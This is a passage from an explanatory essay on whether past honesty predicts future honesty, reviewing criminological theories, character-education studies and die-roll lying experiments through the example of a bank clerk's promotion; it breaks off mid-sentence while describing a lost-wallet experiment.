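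Misconduct may weaken self-control. *Bidirectional associations between self-regulation and deviance from adolescence to adulthood* followed 772 people from age 10–12 to age 30. In adolescence, deviance affected later self-regulation more than the other way round. The analysis covers only departures from each person's long-run average, so the finding is compatible with lasting differences between people.

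The pure version of the theory therefore looks too strong. A weaker version remains plausible, in which people differ in ways that begin early and partly persist, but work, relationships and their own past conduct also affect them. If that version is right, 100 months in a steady job may have made the clerk more trustworthy as well as giving her manager evidence about her.

### What the view predicts for the clerk

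If lasting differences between people decide who offends, the promotion gives the clerk more chances to steal but doesn't change how prone she is to steal compared with other clerks. The manager should expect most thefts by sole signatories to come from the few with low self-control, so he needs to know whether she is one of them.

Her 100 months can help him, but mainly through her conduct outside the vault. If low self-control affects many kinds of behaviour, it should also lead to unexplained absences, quarrels with customers or a charge for drunk driving. A second key-holder prevents none of these, so a file that covers only cash losses omits the more useful evidence.

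A clean record since childhood would be stronger evidence that she is trustworthy. It covers many more opportunities to offend than one guarded vault offers, including those at school, among friends, in first jobs and on unsupervised evenings. It also includes the late teens, when offending is most common. Much of it predates her career, and the fear of losing that career may be what keeps her honest now.

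The Dunedin results allow a rough estimate of how much childhood self-control ratings would change the manager's judgment of a clerk. If opportunists are spread across the levels of childhood self-control in the same way as people with convictions, the manager's starting estimate of 10% would fall to about 5% for a clerk from the highest fifth and rise to about 18% for one from the lowest. Good childhood ratings would therefore be better evidence than 100 clean months at a well-guarded vault, which left the estimate at 10%, but worse than 100 clean months in a job with regular temptation, which cut it to 3.9% or less. Banks seldom have such ratings, and a check for convictions is a weak substitute.

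The theory helps least with the clerk the manager has most reason to fear, the opportunist who waits for better odds before stealing. Waiting shows foresight, which is what Gottfredson and Hirschi mean by high self-control. They would answer that anyone who really considered the long run would see that embezzlement seldom pays, and they denied that white-collar crime needs its own theory. But if some embezzlers do plan ahead, they probably also had good school reports and clean files, so those records would not help the manager spot them.

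## The view that opportunity tempts only some people

A third group of criminologists think that opportunity and propensity multiply, so that neither leads to much crime without the other. If the clerk's promotion made theft ten times as likely for anyone who got the post, a clerk with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing in a given month would have a 1 in 100 chance. A clerk with a 1 in a million chance would have a 1 in 100,000 chance, and a clerk with no chance of stealing would still have none. If opportunity and propensity added instead, the promotion would raise the risk by the same amount for all three clerks.

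### From a temptation to a theft

The Cambridge criminologist Per-Olof Wikström developed the most detailed version of this view, situational action theory. He thinks rules guide people more than self-interest does, and he defines crime as breaking a moral rule that is also a law. *Activity Fields and the Dynamics of Crime* (Wikström, Ceccato and colleagues, 2009) describes how people come to break such rules.

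In situational action theory, the process begins with a setting, which is whatever a person can perceive around her at a given moment. The setting may contain a temptation, or a provocation such as an insult. For example, the clerk is alone at her screen on a Friday evening, short of money, with a payment in front of her that nobody will check. Whether she sees stealing as something she could do then depends on her moral rules. Many people don't see it as an option, so they feel no temptation to resist. Bruinsma (2015) explains in *Situational action theory* that on this account people with strong moral standards do not offend, whatever their level of self-control.

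If the clerk does see theft as an option, whether she steals depends on her own rules and on what the people around her accept and enforce.

| | The setting discourages theft | The setting encourages theft |
|---|---|---|
| **Her own rules discourage theft** | Theft is unlikely | Self-control decides |
| **Her own rules allow theft** | Deterrence decides | Theft is likely |

A clerk needs self-control if she works among people who fiddle their expenses and thinks stealing is wrong, but not so firmly that it never crosses her mind. The second key-holder matters most for a clerk who sees little wrong with stealing. Finally, the clerk acts from habit or after thinking it over. Wikström and his colleagues expect people to act mostly from habit in familiar settings, so the clerk may have counted cash honestly for 100 months without giving it any thought. In an unfamiliar new post, she might have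 to think about it for the first time.

Gottfredson and Hirschi would worry that a clerk who is often late and loses her temper with customers might also steal, but Wikström would worry less if she had firm rules about other people's money.

The theory also implies that controls work on only a minority of people. Wikström, Tseloni and Karlis (2011), in *Do people comply with the law because they fear getting caught?*, argue that most people obey the law because they don't see crime as an option, and that the threat of punishment matters only to those who regularly consider offending. A German survey gives some independent support. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Morals Influence Whether Police Encounters Deter Young Offenders*, young offenders with weak morals thought detection considerably more likely after the police had caught them, but the experience did not affect all offenders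 alike. This result concerns their beliefs about the risk, which may not match what they did next.

### Peterborough, hour by hour

The best evidence for the theory comes from the Peterborough Adolescent and Young Adult Development Study (PADS+), which follows 716 randomly chosen young people from an English city and nearby villages. Once a year between the ages of 13 and 17, they went through four recent days hour by hour with an interviewer, reporting where they had been, who was with them, what they were doing and whether they had committed a crime. The interviews covered about 209,000 waking hours and recorded 141 crimes, committed by 74 of the teenagers.

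The researchers measured propensity with a questionnaire that asked teenagers how wrong they thought 16 acts were, from cycling through a red light to robbing someone with a weapon, and whether they agreed with eight statements such as "I lose my temper pretty easily". The low-propensity group scored at least one standard deviation below the average, and the high-propensity group at least one above it. The researchers then compared hours spent with friends and no supervising adult, a setting they expected to favour crime, with all other waking hours.

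| Propensity | Crimes per 1,000 hours, with friends and no supervising adult | Crimes per 1,000 hours, all other waking time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| High | 8.4 | 0.9 |

In both the medium- and high-propensity groups, teenagers committed roughly nine times as much crime when out of adult sight, as expected if propensity to crime and opportunity multiply each other's effects. In areas with many pubs and nightclubs, the high-propensity group's rate reached 11.3 crimes per 1,000 hours, while the low-propensity group's rate was still 0.0. Only one low-propensity teenager reported any crime.

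Wikström and his colleagues describe the low group as practically immune to such settings, which is a little stronger than their figures allow. The group committed no crimes while with friends and no supervising adult, but it spent only about 3,000 hours that way. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 1 crime per 1,000 hours, which is far below the high group's rate but not very far below the medium group's. The real limit is higher, because the hours came from a limited number of teenagers and are not independent.

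Wikström, Mann and Hardie (2018), in *Young people's differential vulnerability to criminogenic exposure*, reanalysed the same interviews with a neural network, a flexible statistical model trained to estimate the chance of a crime in any given hour. Propensity contributed most to the predictions, and being unsupervised added a good deal. A setting that favoured crime multiplied the chance by roughly the same factor at every level of propensity. The increase was negligible for low-propensity teenagers, and for the lowest of them it was not statistically significant. This leaves open whether some people have zero propensity or just a very small one. The difference hardly matters for a single clerk, but it might be noticeable across a bank's 50,000 clerks.

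They also estimated that crime would fall by 63% if every teenager's propensity fell by one standard deviation, and by 15% if their exposure to settings that favour crime fell by the same amount. They add that these estimates don't establish which policies could bring about either change. Opportunity can be easier to reduce in practice, since a bank can quickly install a second lock but nobody knows how to make its clerks more moral by a comparable amount.

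Some of the ninefold difference may also reflect the teenagers' plans and not the setting, because they chose where to spend their time. A boy who wants to smash a street light may go looking for friends and avoid adults. Teenagers who had already shoplifted may have rated shoplifting as less wrong because they had done it. About half the crimes were violent and only about 20 were thefts, so the study provides little evidence about embezzlement. The researchers did not test the step that makes the theory distinctive, in which a person either sees the crime as an option or does not.

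### Testing the multiplication directly

Other researchers have tested the idea with surveys. They usually score people on self-control and on opportunity, multiply the two scores, and check whether the product predicts crime beyond what the separate scores predict. Statisticians call such an effect an interaction.

In *Testing the Core Empirical Implications of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory*, Grasmick, Tittle and colleagues (1993) tested the theory on a random sample of 389 adults in Oklahoma City. The product of low self-control and opportunity predicted crime. But opportunity also had a separate effect on both fraud and force, which they had not expected from the theory. For fraud, this separate effect was nearly as large as that of the product.

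Longshore's *Self-control and Criminal Opportunity* (1998) used earlier measurements of drug-using offenders to predict their later crimes. Self-control, opportunity and their interaction were all significant predictors of both property crime and crime against people, but together they explained only about 4% of the variation in each. A second paper with the same main title, by Longshore and Turner (1998), analysed 522 offenders and found the interaction for fraud but not for force.

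Another approach is to describe a situation and ask people what they would do. Nagin and Paternoster (1993), in *Enduring Individual Differences and Rational Choice Theories of Crime*, gave 699 University of Maryland students short stories about drink-driving and theft, and the men also got one about sexual assault. The students estimated the chance that they would do what the character did, how likely they were to be found out, how much they stood to lose and how much fun it would be. The table gives the change in the stated chance of offending when each factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their average.

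| Factor | Theft | Drink-driving | Sexual assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of self-control | +39% | +17% | +83% |
| Expected pleasure | +67% | +23% | +55% |
| Expected punishment and disapproval | −17% | −22% | −40% |
| Expected shame | −18% | −18% | −20% |

Character and incentives mattered to a similar degree. Nagin and Paternoster did not include a product of the two, so their results can't show whether the two effects multiply. They also acknowledge that students may have adjusted their answers about costs to fit what they had said they would do.

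The share of students who saw "no chance" of offending is closer to Wikström's idea. It was 85% for sexual assault, 63% for theft and 33% for drink-driving. The researchers also randomly varied details of the stories, such as whether the thief took $20 or $60, and none of the details in the theft story changed the students' stated intentions. It is easy to tell a researcher "no chance", but the differences between the offences suggest that the number of people open to temptation depends heavily on the act.

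That may help to explain an unexpected result. Seipel (1999), in *Die Bedeutung von Gelegenheitsstrukturen in der 'General Theory of Crime'*, asked 508 licensed drivers in the German state of Lower Saxony whether they would drive home drunk at two in the morning. In one version they could take a short back route with little risk of being stopped, and in the other they faced a longer drive on a main road. Seipel expected self-control to matter more on the back route, where the opportunity was better, but it explained only 11% of the variation in answers there, against 25% for the main road. He suggests that even self-controlled people are inclined to drive when the risk is small, but that when the risk is larger, self-controlled people hold back and impulsive people don't.

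If that is right, improving the odds leads people to offend who would otherwise have behaved well. Seipel warns that drink-driving may be a special case, because many people regard it as a minor offence. Opportunity may tempt almost everyone to commit such offences, as supporters of the opportunity view say, but only a few to commit serious theft.

The idea that both factors matter also fits the finding that offenders commit many types of crime over the years but tend to specialise over short periods. McGloin, Sullivan and colleagues (2007), in *Local Life Circumstances and Offending Specialization/Versatility*, found that both lasting propensity and changes in a person's life, such as a job, a marriage or heavy drinking, affected how much offenders specialised in the short term.

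### Asking people about their opportunities

A weakness of the Oklahoma City survey is that it relied on respondents to report their own opportunities. According to Seipel, they said how often in the past five years they had been in situations where an act of force or fraud would have been easy, "gratifying at the moment" and unlikely to come to light quickly. Suppose two clerks each spend ten minutes alone with an open till. One notices that she could take £50, and the other notices that the receipts are out of order. The first would report an opportunity and the second would not, although they were in the same position.

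If Wikström is right that individuals differ in whether they see a crime as an option, people's reports of their opportunities measure propensity as well as opportunity. People with more propensity will report more opportunities, so opportunity will seem to predict crime even if everyone's settings are identical. It also becomes harder to tell whether propensity and opportunity multiply each other's effects, because the opportunity score already partly measures propensity. Longshore and Turner instead used gender and the number of friends involved in crime as stand-ins for opportunity, but both could reflect many other things.

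Gottfredson and Hirschi responded to the Oklahoma City survey by arguing that opportunities for crime in general are limitless, while opportunities for a particular crime may be scarce. Self-control and opportunity might therefore interact for a specific crime but not for crime in general. Seipel thinks this protects their theory from refutation. That complaint is fair, although the distinction is sensible.

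### What the view predicts for the clerk

The promotion does not make a clerk who never considers stealing any more likely to steal, but under dual control her record looks exactly like an opportunist's. The earlier estimate of a 9.3% risk in the first year assumed that 10% of clerks are opportunists. It is an average over clerks whose individual risk is either zero or about 93%, and the manager cannot tell from 100 months of dual control which risk a clerk has.

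He would learn far more from one clean year with sole signature. Of every 100 clerks promoted, about 91 would finish that year with a clean record. Fewer than one of those 91 would be an opportunist, and their average risk for the following year would be about 0.7%. These figures assume that the bank notices every theft and that the share of opportunists is fixed at 10%. If Seipel's result also holds for embezzlement, looser controls would tempt some clerks who had never considered stealing, and 10% would be too low.

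The manager would do better to look for occasions when the clerk could have gained without anyone knowing, such as an overpayment that she reported herself, than to ask her how wrong she thinks stealing is. The researchers in Peterborough asked teenagers that question, but they promised them confidentiality. The clerk might not answer candidly, because she wants the job.

The three views part on these points:

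- **Whether opportunity creates new offenders.** Clarke thinks that easy chances can draw in people with no inclination to offend. Gottfredson and Hirschi think that they mainly give people with low self-control more to do, and Wikström that they affect only people who see the offence as an option.
- **Whether honesty carries over from one setting to another.** It should do so only weakly if settings decide, and strongly if self-control does. For Wikström it depends on whether a person was honest because of her own rules or because of the controls.
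- **Who responds when the gain rises or the risk of detection falls.** It could be nearly everyone, mostly the impulsive, or only those already considering the offence.
- **Whether one kind of misconduct predicts another.** Gottfredson and Hirschi would count a drunk-driving charge against a clerk. Felson and Clarke stress that each crime has its own opportunities, and Wikström would ask about her rules on theft in particular.
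- **Whether time under good controls changes a person or only hides what she is like.** Gottfredson and Hirschi expect little change after childhood. Wikström allows that long exposure to a setting can alter propensity in either direction.

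## Whether honesty carries over from one situation to another

American schools in the 1920s mostly assumed that a child who learned virtues such as honesty in class would also be honest at home and later in business. The clerk's manager assumes much the same when he treats careful counting in the vault as evidence of how the clerk will behave at a payment screen. Two researchers in the 1920s gave thousands of children the chance to cheat and compared what each child did on different occasions.

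### Giving 10,865 children the chance to cheat

Fairchild (2006) recounts in *Character Education in the United States* that a group of religious educators wanted an objective way to judge moral teaching, and John D. Rockefeller paid for the research. In 1924 the organisers appointed Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist. They spent five years at Teachers College, Columbia University, on the Character Education Inquiry. For the part on deceit, they tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each. The pupils came from 23 groups, including an orphanage, village schools and expensive private schools.

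Hartshorne and May wanted tests that looked like ordinary school life, gave every child the same chance to cheat and showed clearly who had done so. Their first idea was to give neighbouring pupils slightly different versions of a test, so that anyone who copied would copy wrong answers. They tried this on some sixth-graders and two university classes, but gave it up because they could seldom be sure whether a wrong answer had been copied or was the student's own mistake.

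Letting children mark their own papers worked better. In one test, a class answered 120 multiple-choice questions on the meanings of words. The researchers collected the papers and recorded every answer. At a later lesson they returned the papers with an answer key, and the children marked their own unsupervised. The researchers then compared each paper with the record to find any answers the child had changed.

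Other tests detected cheating through improbable success. In one, a child had to complete a wooden block puzzle with eyes closed. The chance of doing so three times in a row without looking was 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeped. Honest children were rarely misjudged this way, but those who peeped and still failed went undetected. In athletic contests, such as grip strength, an examiner measured what each child could do, then let the child try again alone and report the result. A claim well above the measured best counted as deceit.

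To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, apparently left over from another puzzle. The pupils later dropped their boxes into a large container at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes to match the seating plan, so they knew who had kept the money.

The children had 22 chances to cheat in classwork, four in athletics, two in party games and one in homework. They also had three chances to steal and 46 questions they could answer with a lie. Hartshorne and May said that they had measured deception only in these types of situation, not in general.

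### The same child in different tests

Children were quite consistent when the test stayed the same. Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett report in their 1991 textbook *The Person and the Situation* that copying from the answer key on one general-knowledge test correlated at 0.79 with copying from the key on a parallel test six months later. The average correlation between different kinds of honesty test was only about 0.23. Even small changes to the task, such as putting dots in squares instead of crossing out letters, changed how much children cheated. Most children cheated at some chances but not at others, unlike the clerks in the earlier calculations, who either never stole or were opportunists.

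Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single trait that a child carries from the classroom to the playground. According to Fairchild, they called this the "doctrine of specificity". They thought a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on whether the child sees what the act implies. Two children could therefore behave differently in the same situation, because they may differ in what they have learned and understood. Children did not become much more consistent between the fifth and eighth grades.

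A child's knowledge of right and wrong had no specific relation to that child's conduct either, although the standards of a group were related to how the group behaved. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) describes the tests of moral knowledge. Hartshorne and May kept these separate from their tests of conduct because they did not want to assume that the two go together. In one, children had to say whether it was true that a youngster who can cheat without being caught shows more good sense than one who does not cheat. In the Peterborough study, by contrast, teenagers who thought various crimes less wrong committed far more of them. The two results may be compatible, because a child can know which answer adults want without agreeing with it, and the Peterborough interviewers asked for the teenagers' own opinions in confidence.

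### Looking for a general factor

Other researchers reexamined the Inquiry's correlations and found more consistency in them than Hartshorne and May had. J. B. Maller had studied cooperation for the Inquiry as a graduate student. His *General and Specific Factors in Character* (1934) applied a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman had used to study general intelligence.

The method checks whether one shared factor could produce all the correlations among a set of tests. Suppose that tests of honesty, cooperation, persistence and inhibition depend on such a factor to the extent of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their figures:

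- honesty with cooperation 0.30, and persistence with inhibition 0.12
- honesty with persistence 0.24, and cooperation with inhibition 0.15

Multiplying the two correlations in each line gives 0.036 both times. Spearman called the gap between such products a tetrad difference. If one factor explains all the correlations, the gap is zero apart from sampling error.

Maller concluded that the Inquiry's tests shared a factor, which he interpreted as a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. This is close to what Gottfredson and Hirschi later called self-control. However, he inferred the factor from small differences between products of correlations. When all the correlations are near 0.2, their products are all near 0.04 and the differences are bound to be small, so the method would have had trouble detecting any second factor.

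In *Generality of honesty reconsidered*, Burton (1963) used a later technique that finds the weighted total of the tests that captures the most variation between children. A single general factor accounted for roughly 35 to 40% of that variation. This is much the same finding as the low average correlation between the tests, so it does not refute specificity. Six unrelated tests would still give a first factor of about 17%, because each test makes up one-sixth of the total, and six tests that all correlate with one another at 0.23 would give a first factor of 36%.

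Burton thought that children have some general tendency to resist temptation, but he agreed with Hartshorne and May that people don't divide into the honest and the dishonest. He suggested that honesty spreads from one situation to another either because the situations look alike or because the person has learned to think of them as the same kind of thing. A clerk who thinks putting through a false invoice is stealing, just like taking banknotes, should be as honest at the payment screen as in the vault, while a clerk who thinks of it as bending the rules may not be.

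### Mischel's critique and the power of averages

The dispute spread to the whole of personality psychology in 1968, when Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that broad traits predict what people do in particular situations much less well than psychologists had supposed. Correlations between a measure of personality and behaviour seldom exceeded 0.3, and the Inquiry was among his main evidence. The philosopher John Doris defends much of Mischel's argument in *Character and Consistency*. He argues that we are justified in calling someone honest only if she behaves honestly with a probability well above chance in situations that call for honesty. At least some of those situations must be "diagnostic", meaning that many people would fail them, and the vault under dual control was not diagnostic in this sense.

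The psychologist Seymour Epstein gave the best-known reply in 1979. He argued that one act is a poor measure of a person, just as one question is a poor measure of how much a student knows, so psychologists should average over many acts. When he did so, the correlations rose to high levels.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how far averaging can raise them. Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at r. We can split each score into a part that all the tests share, with variance r, and a part peculiar to that test, with variance 1 − r. If we add up k tests, the shared part is the same each time, so its variance grows to k²r. The peculiar parts partly cancel out, and their variance grows only to k(1 − r). The reliability of the total is the shared variance divided by all the variance:

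reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2 and ten tests, this is 10 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), so a ten-test score would correlate at about 0.71 with a score from ten other tests of the same kind. Epstein was right that weak correlations between single acts can exist alongside large, lasting differences in average conduct.

But the manager wants to predict behavior in one new situation, not an average over ten. The correlation for one situation is r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r), which rises much more slowly. The last column of the table gives the chance that a child in the more honest half on the tests already taken is also in the more honest half on one new test, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50%.

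| Different tests already taken | Correlation with an equal number of new tests | Correlation with one new test | Chance of being in the more honest half again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 64% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 | 65% |

Even a perfect measure of children's general honesty would therefore explain only 20% of the variation in their results on a single new test. The other 80% comes from that test and how each child responds to it.

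The table's figures also apply only if the tests are all different, and the clerk's 100 months were nearly the same test repeated. If repeated trials of one test correlate at 0.79, as the answer-key tests did, repeating that test indefinitely raises its correlation with a different test only from 0.20 to about 0.23. Using ten different tests raises it to 0.38. A short record in varied settings can therefore predict conduct in a new setting better than a long record in one.

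In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer gave Mischel's critics another argument. They expressed the results of some of social psychology's most famous demonstrations of the power of situations, including experiments on obedience and on helping strangers, as correlations. These were around 0.4, not much larger than the correlations Mischel had called disappointing. Doris replies that no situationist he knows of thinks situations explain nearly everything. He accepts that people differ, but rejects the idea that they have broad traits that show up reliably across very different situations. He allows for "local" traits, such as being reliably honest in one kind of situation and reliably dishonest in another that looks surprisingly similar. He also points out that most of us see other people in a narrow range of settings, so we may attribute regular behavior to their character when it comes from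 their routine.

### Testing the same people again

More recent studies have tested adults, usually with tasks in which people can gain by cheating and nobody can prove that a given person lied. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (2024), Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues measured dishonesty three times in 1,916 people from varied backgrounds, up to three years apart. The tasks varied, and people could lie either to make money or to avoid tedious work. According to Boing Boing's *Study shows cheaters gonna cheat* (2025), the researchers used a statistical model, found "strong consistency" in most cases, and attributed it to lasting differences between people.

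They needed a model because the raw reports hide how consistent people are. Suppose that people toss a coin in private and earn money if they report heads. If 30% always claim heads and 70% always tell the truth, then 65% will report heads in any round, but more than half of them will be truth-tellers who tossed heads. The reports from two rounds would correlate at only 0.23, even though everyone followed the same rule both times. Any study that compares only the raw reports from such tasks will make people look less consistent than they are. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the Inquiry's 0.23, because Hartshorne and May could usually see what each child had done.

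Thielmann and colleagues' result is strong evidence that dishonesty is stable over time in adults, and it counts against the strong claim that opportunity decides who offends. It is weaker evidence that dishonesty carries over to different kinds of situations, because they deliberately used situations with a similar structure. Each time, people made a private claim that nobody could check, for a modest reward. Even Doris would expect some consistency there, since he accepts that conduct can be stable when similar situations recur.

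*Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* (2020) compares tasks that are less alike. In its first experiment, 65 people decided whether to place each of 30 balls according to a rule that cost them money to follow, and on average they followed it for about 22. About a week later they reported die rolls, with a reason to exaggerate. Their reports averaged 3.86, while honest reports would average 3.5. The more often people had followed the rule, the lower the rolls they reported, with a correlation of −0.29. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.5.

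Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, avoided the problem of lucky reports by giving 63 people tasks with a measurable result. The participants looked for differences between pictures, threw for accuracy and did a test of strength, and the researchers compared the scores they claimed with the scores they achieved. People who scored higher on "social desirability", a measure of the wish to make a good impression, exaggerated their scores more. A candidate who sounds upright in an interview may therefore not be more honest, though 63 people is again a small sample.

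### How fast prediction falls

Honesty in situations that have tested a person does predict honesty in a new one, but the prediction weakens quickly as the situations become less alike. By the Inquiry's figures, a child in the more honest half on one answer-key test had about a 79% chance of being in the more honest half on a parallel test six months later. On a different kind of honesty test, the chance was about 57%. Some of this drop is measurement error. If the different tests were all as repeatable as the answer-key test, removing the error would raise the average correlation between them from 0.23 to 0.29. If their reliability were only 0.5, it would rise to 0.46. These corrections support Epstein's point, but even a correlation of 0.46 would leave most of the variation unexplained.

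The evidence does not show the full curve between these two points. The Inquiry's results suggest a steep fall at first, since changing the task within the same classroom changed how much children cheated. After that, the correlation seems to level off at a low figure above zero, which is hard to explain if people have no general tendency toward honesty or dishonesty. The temptations were small both for the children and in the recent experiments, so these results may understate how consistent people are about acts they consider serious. Wikström would expect a person with a firm rule against theft to follow it nearly everywhere, and a weak average correlation could hide a minority of such people.

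The manager should therefore ask how closely the clerk's past temptations resembled the new one. Her months in the vault were so unlike the new job that, on this evidence, he should give them little weight even if she had occasionally had the chance to steal. He would learn more from how she behaved in several different situations, for example, whether she claimed expenses honestly when nobody asked for receipts, recorded her own hours accurately and returned the change from the petty cash.

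## How stakes and the risk of detection change cheating

Expense claims, timesheets and petty cash would show the manager how the clerk behaves when the sums are small and nobody is likely to check. The new post will involve larger sums and different checks. Economists have a standard model of how people respond when the gain or the risk changes, and its simplest form does not include character.

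### Becker's calculation

The economist Gary Becker set out the model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who considers an offence weighs what she would gain against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Let Y be her wealth after the offence, f the penalty, p the detection probability and U(Y) the value she places on having Y. The offence is then worth

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

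and she commits it if this exceeds the value of staying honest. If she cares only about how much money she can expect to end up with, she offends whenever the gain is greater than p × f.

Suppose the clerk could pay herself $5,000 with a false invoice, that the bank would notice one such payment in 20, and that losing her job and facing prosecution would cost her the equivalent of $60,000. The expected penalty is $3,000, so she steals. The bank could deter her by noticing one payment in ten, which raises the expected penalty to $6,000. If it left its checks unchanged, the penalty would have to exceed $100,000 to deter her.

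The formula can count the clerk's guilt as a loss. But *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) reports that for decades economists assumed that only money mattered. On that assumption, everyone is an opportunist. Anyone who can gain by lying and cannot be detected will lie and claim as much as possible.

### Lying about a die

In 2013 Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published a simple way to test that prediction. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays according to the report. If the rate is $1 a point, a participant who rolls a two can gain $4 by claiming a six.

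As with a private coin toss, no single report proves that anyone lied. But 600 honest people should report about 100 sixes and an average of 3.5. If a group of 600 reports 200 sixes, some of them lied, although the researcher can't tell which. The method therefore measures how much a group lies while keeping p, each person's chance of being caught, at zero.

Abeler and colleagues combined 90 studies, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries, that used this method or a close variant, such as a private coin toss. They put all reports on a scale where 0 is the average if everyone is honest and 1 means that everyone claims the highest payoff. The average was 0.234. With a die that pays $1 a point, this corresponds to an average payment of about $4.09, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed the highest payoff. On average, participants passed up about three-quarters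 of what they could have gained by lying.

Some participants must have lied by less than they could have, so the 23.4% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of people are liars and the rest are honest. If 23.4% of participants always claimed a six and everyone else told the truth, only about 13% of reports would be fives. But in almost all the experiments with six outcomes, participants reported the second-highest one more often than the 17% expected from honest people.

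Repeated coin tosses show more about individuals than a single toss does, since a person is unlikely to win every time by luck. Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 20 participants always claimed the winning side. The true share of opportunists could be higher, because a careful one might admit to a few losses to avoid suspicion. Even so, most people did not behave as predicted by a model in which people care only about money.

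### Being honest and being seen as honest

Adding a cost of lying can repair Becker's calculation, but the kind of cost isn't obvious. Eleven of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered fitted the results of the 90 studies, so they ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to distinguish between those models.

In one experiment, participants drew a ball from an urn in private and reported whether it was a winning one. When the share of winning balls rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to claim a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. Claiming a win looks less suspicious when winning balls are common. If people simply disliked lying, the mix of balls should have made no difference.

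In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see whether each report was true. Participants were anonymous and faced no penalty for lying, but they still exaggerated less than when nobody could know the truth. Changing their beliefs about other people's honesty had no significant effect on their own reports.

Only two models passed all the tests, and in both, people want to be honest and to be seen as honest. In the simplest version, a person feels a fixed amount of discomfort when she tells any lie. She also feels discomfort that rises with the probability an observer would assign to her report being a lie.

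The second cost depends on the setting, which makes the clerk's file harder for the manager to interpret. Missing banknotes look like theft, but a false invoice is hard to spot among thousands of real ones. A clerk who mainly wanted to seem honest would have had good reason to leave the vault alone but would have less reason to avoid the invoice. A wish to be honest would restrain her in both places, but her 100 months in the vault can't show which motive she has.

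### Whether larger rewards produce more lies

In Becker's model, people cheat more as the reward for cheating grows. In the studies that Abeler and colleagues collected, the most someone could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, a 500-fold difference, but the size of the gain had almost no effect on what people reported. For each extra dollar at stake, the average report fell by 0.005 on their scale in comparisons between studies, and rose by 0.003 in comparisons between groups within the same study.

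Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, found across 565 experiments that dishonesty depended on the size of the reward as well as on personal characteristics such as age and gender. The experiments included matrix tasks, in which people solve number puzzles and report their own scores, and sender–receiver games, in which one person knows which of two options pays the other player more and can gain by recommending the wrong one. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, reported that larger rewards increased lying in the games with a second player but not in the tasks without one. They add that a lie in those games also changes how much one player earns compared with the other, so the games don't measure only people's reluctance to lie.

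Averages across such varied experiments are hard to interpret. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2023) examined Gerlach and colleagues' finding that 52% of people lie in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. The participants in one of the studies coded as "nobody lied" were 12 Franciscan nuns. In a study coded as "everybody lied", students could choose between a game in which they could cheat and a better-paid one in which they couldn't. Those who chose the first game cheated, as would be expected, but they were only 47% of the students.

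The bloggers also found that Gerlach and colleagues had counted one paper as 48 experiments because it covered 16 countries and three conditions. The paper offered people a chocolate for reporting the right side of a coin. Counting it once would have raised the coin-flip average from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues acknowledged two errors and corrected their data. They replied that the gap between the two tasks was still 20 percentage points, and that the share of liars had not been their main measure.

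The critique also applies to Abeler and colleagues' figure of 0.234, which describes the experiments that researchers happened to run and is therefore a poor estimate of how honest people are in general. The critique is less of a problem for comparisons within a study, where the researchers change the reward and keep the rest of the design the same.

One such comparison suggests why rewards seem not to matter. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, confirmed that lying did not increase with the reward in the usual game. They then used a "mind game", in which the participant thinks of a number, sees the result of a roll and says whether the two match. Since the number exists only in her head, nobody can expose the lie. People lied more in this version, and their lying increased with the reward. Kajackaite and Gneezy concluded that many people have a fixed cost of lying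 and lie once the reward exceeds it, but that fear of exposure hides this in the usual game.

The fear of being caught may grow faster than the reward. Le Maux and colleagues had 560 people click on boxes hiding the numbers one to six and report the first number they saw. The software recorded that number, but participants knew nobody would punish them for a false report. They cheated much less when a report could earn €4 to €24 than when it could earn €1 to €6.

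Le Maux and colleagues' model allows for this result. Suppose someone sees a three and considers claiming a six. The lie gains her €3 at €1 a point and €12 at €4 a point. If each euro claimed also brings 60 cents' worth of worry about her reputation, the worry amounts to €3.60 on the €6 claim and €14.40 on the €24 claim, so the larger reward makes the lie less attractive. At 40 cents per euro, the larger reward makes it more attractive. Two people who differ only slightly in how much they mind looking dishonest could therefore respond to a higher reward in opposite ways.

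The question remains open. In April 2026, Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered a new test of it, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*.

Outside the laboratory, a larger sum can make people more honest. In 2019 Alain Cohn and colleagues reported an experiment in which research assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the front desks of hotels, banks, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Each wallet contained an email address for the owner. The staff contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with about $13. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried about $94:

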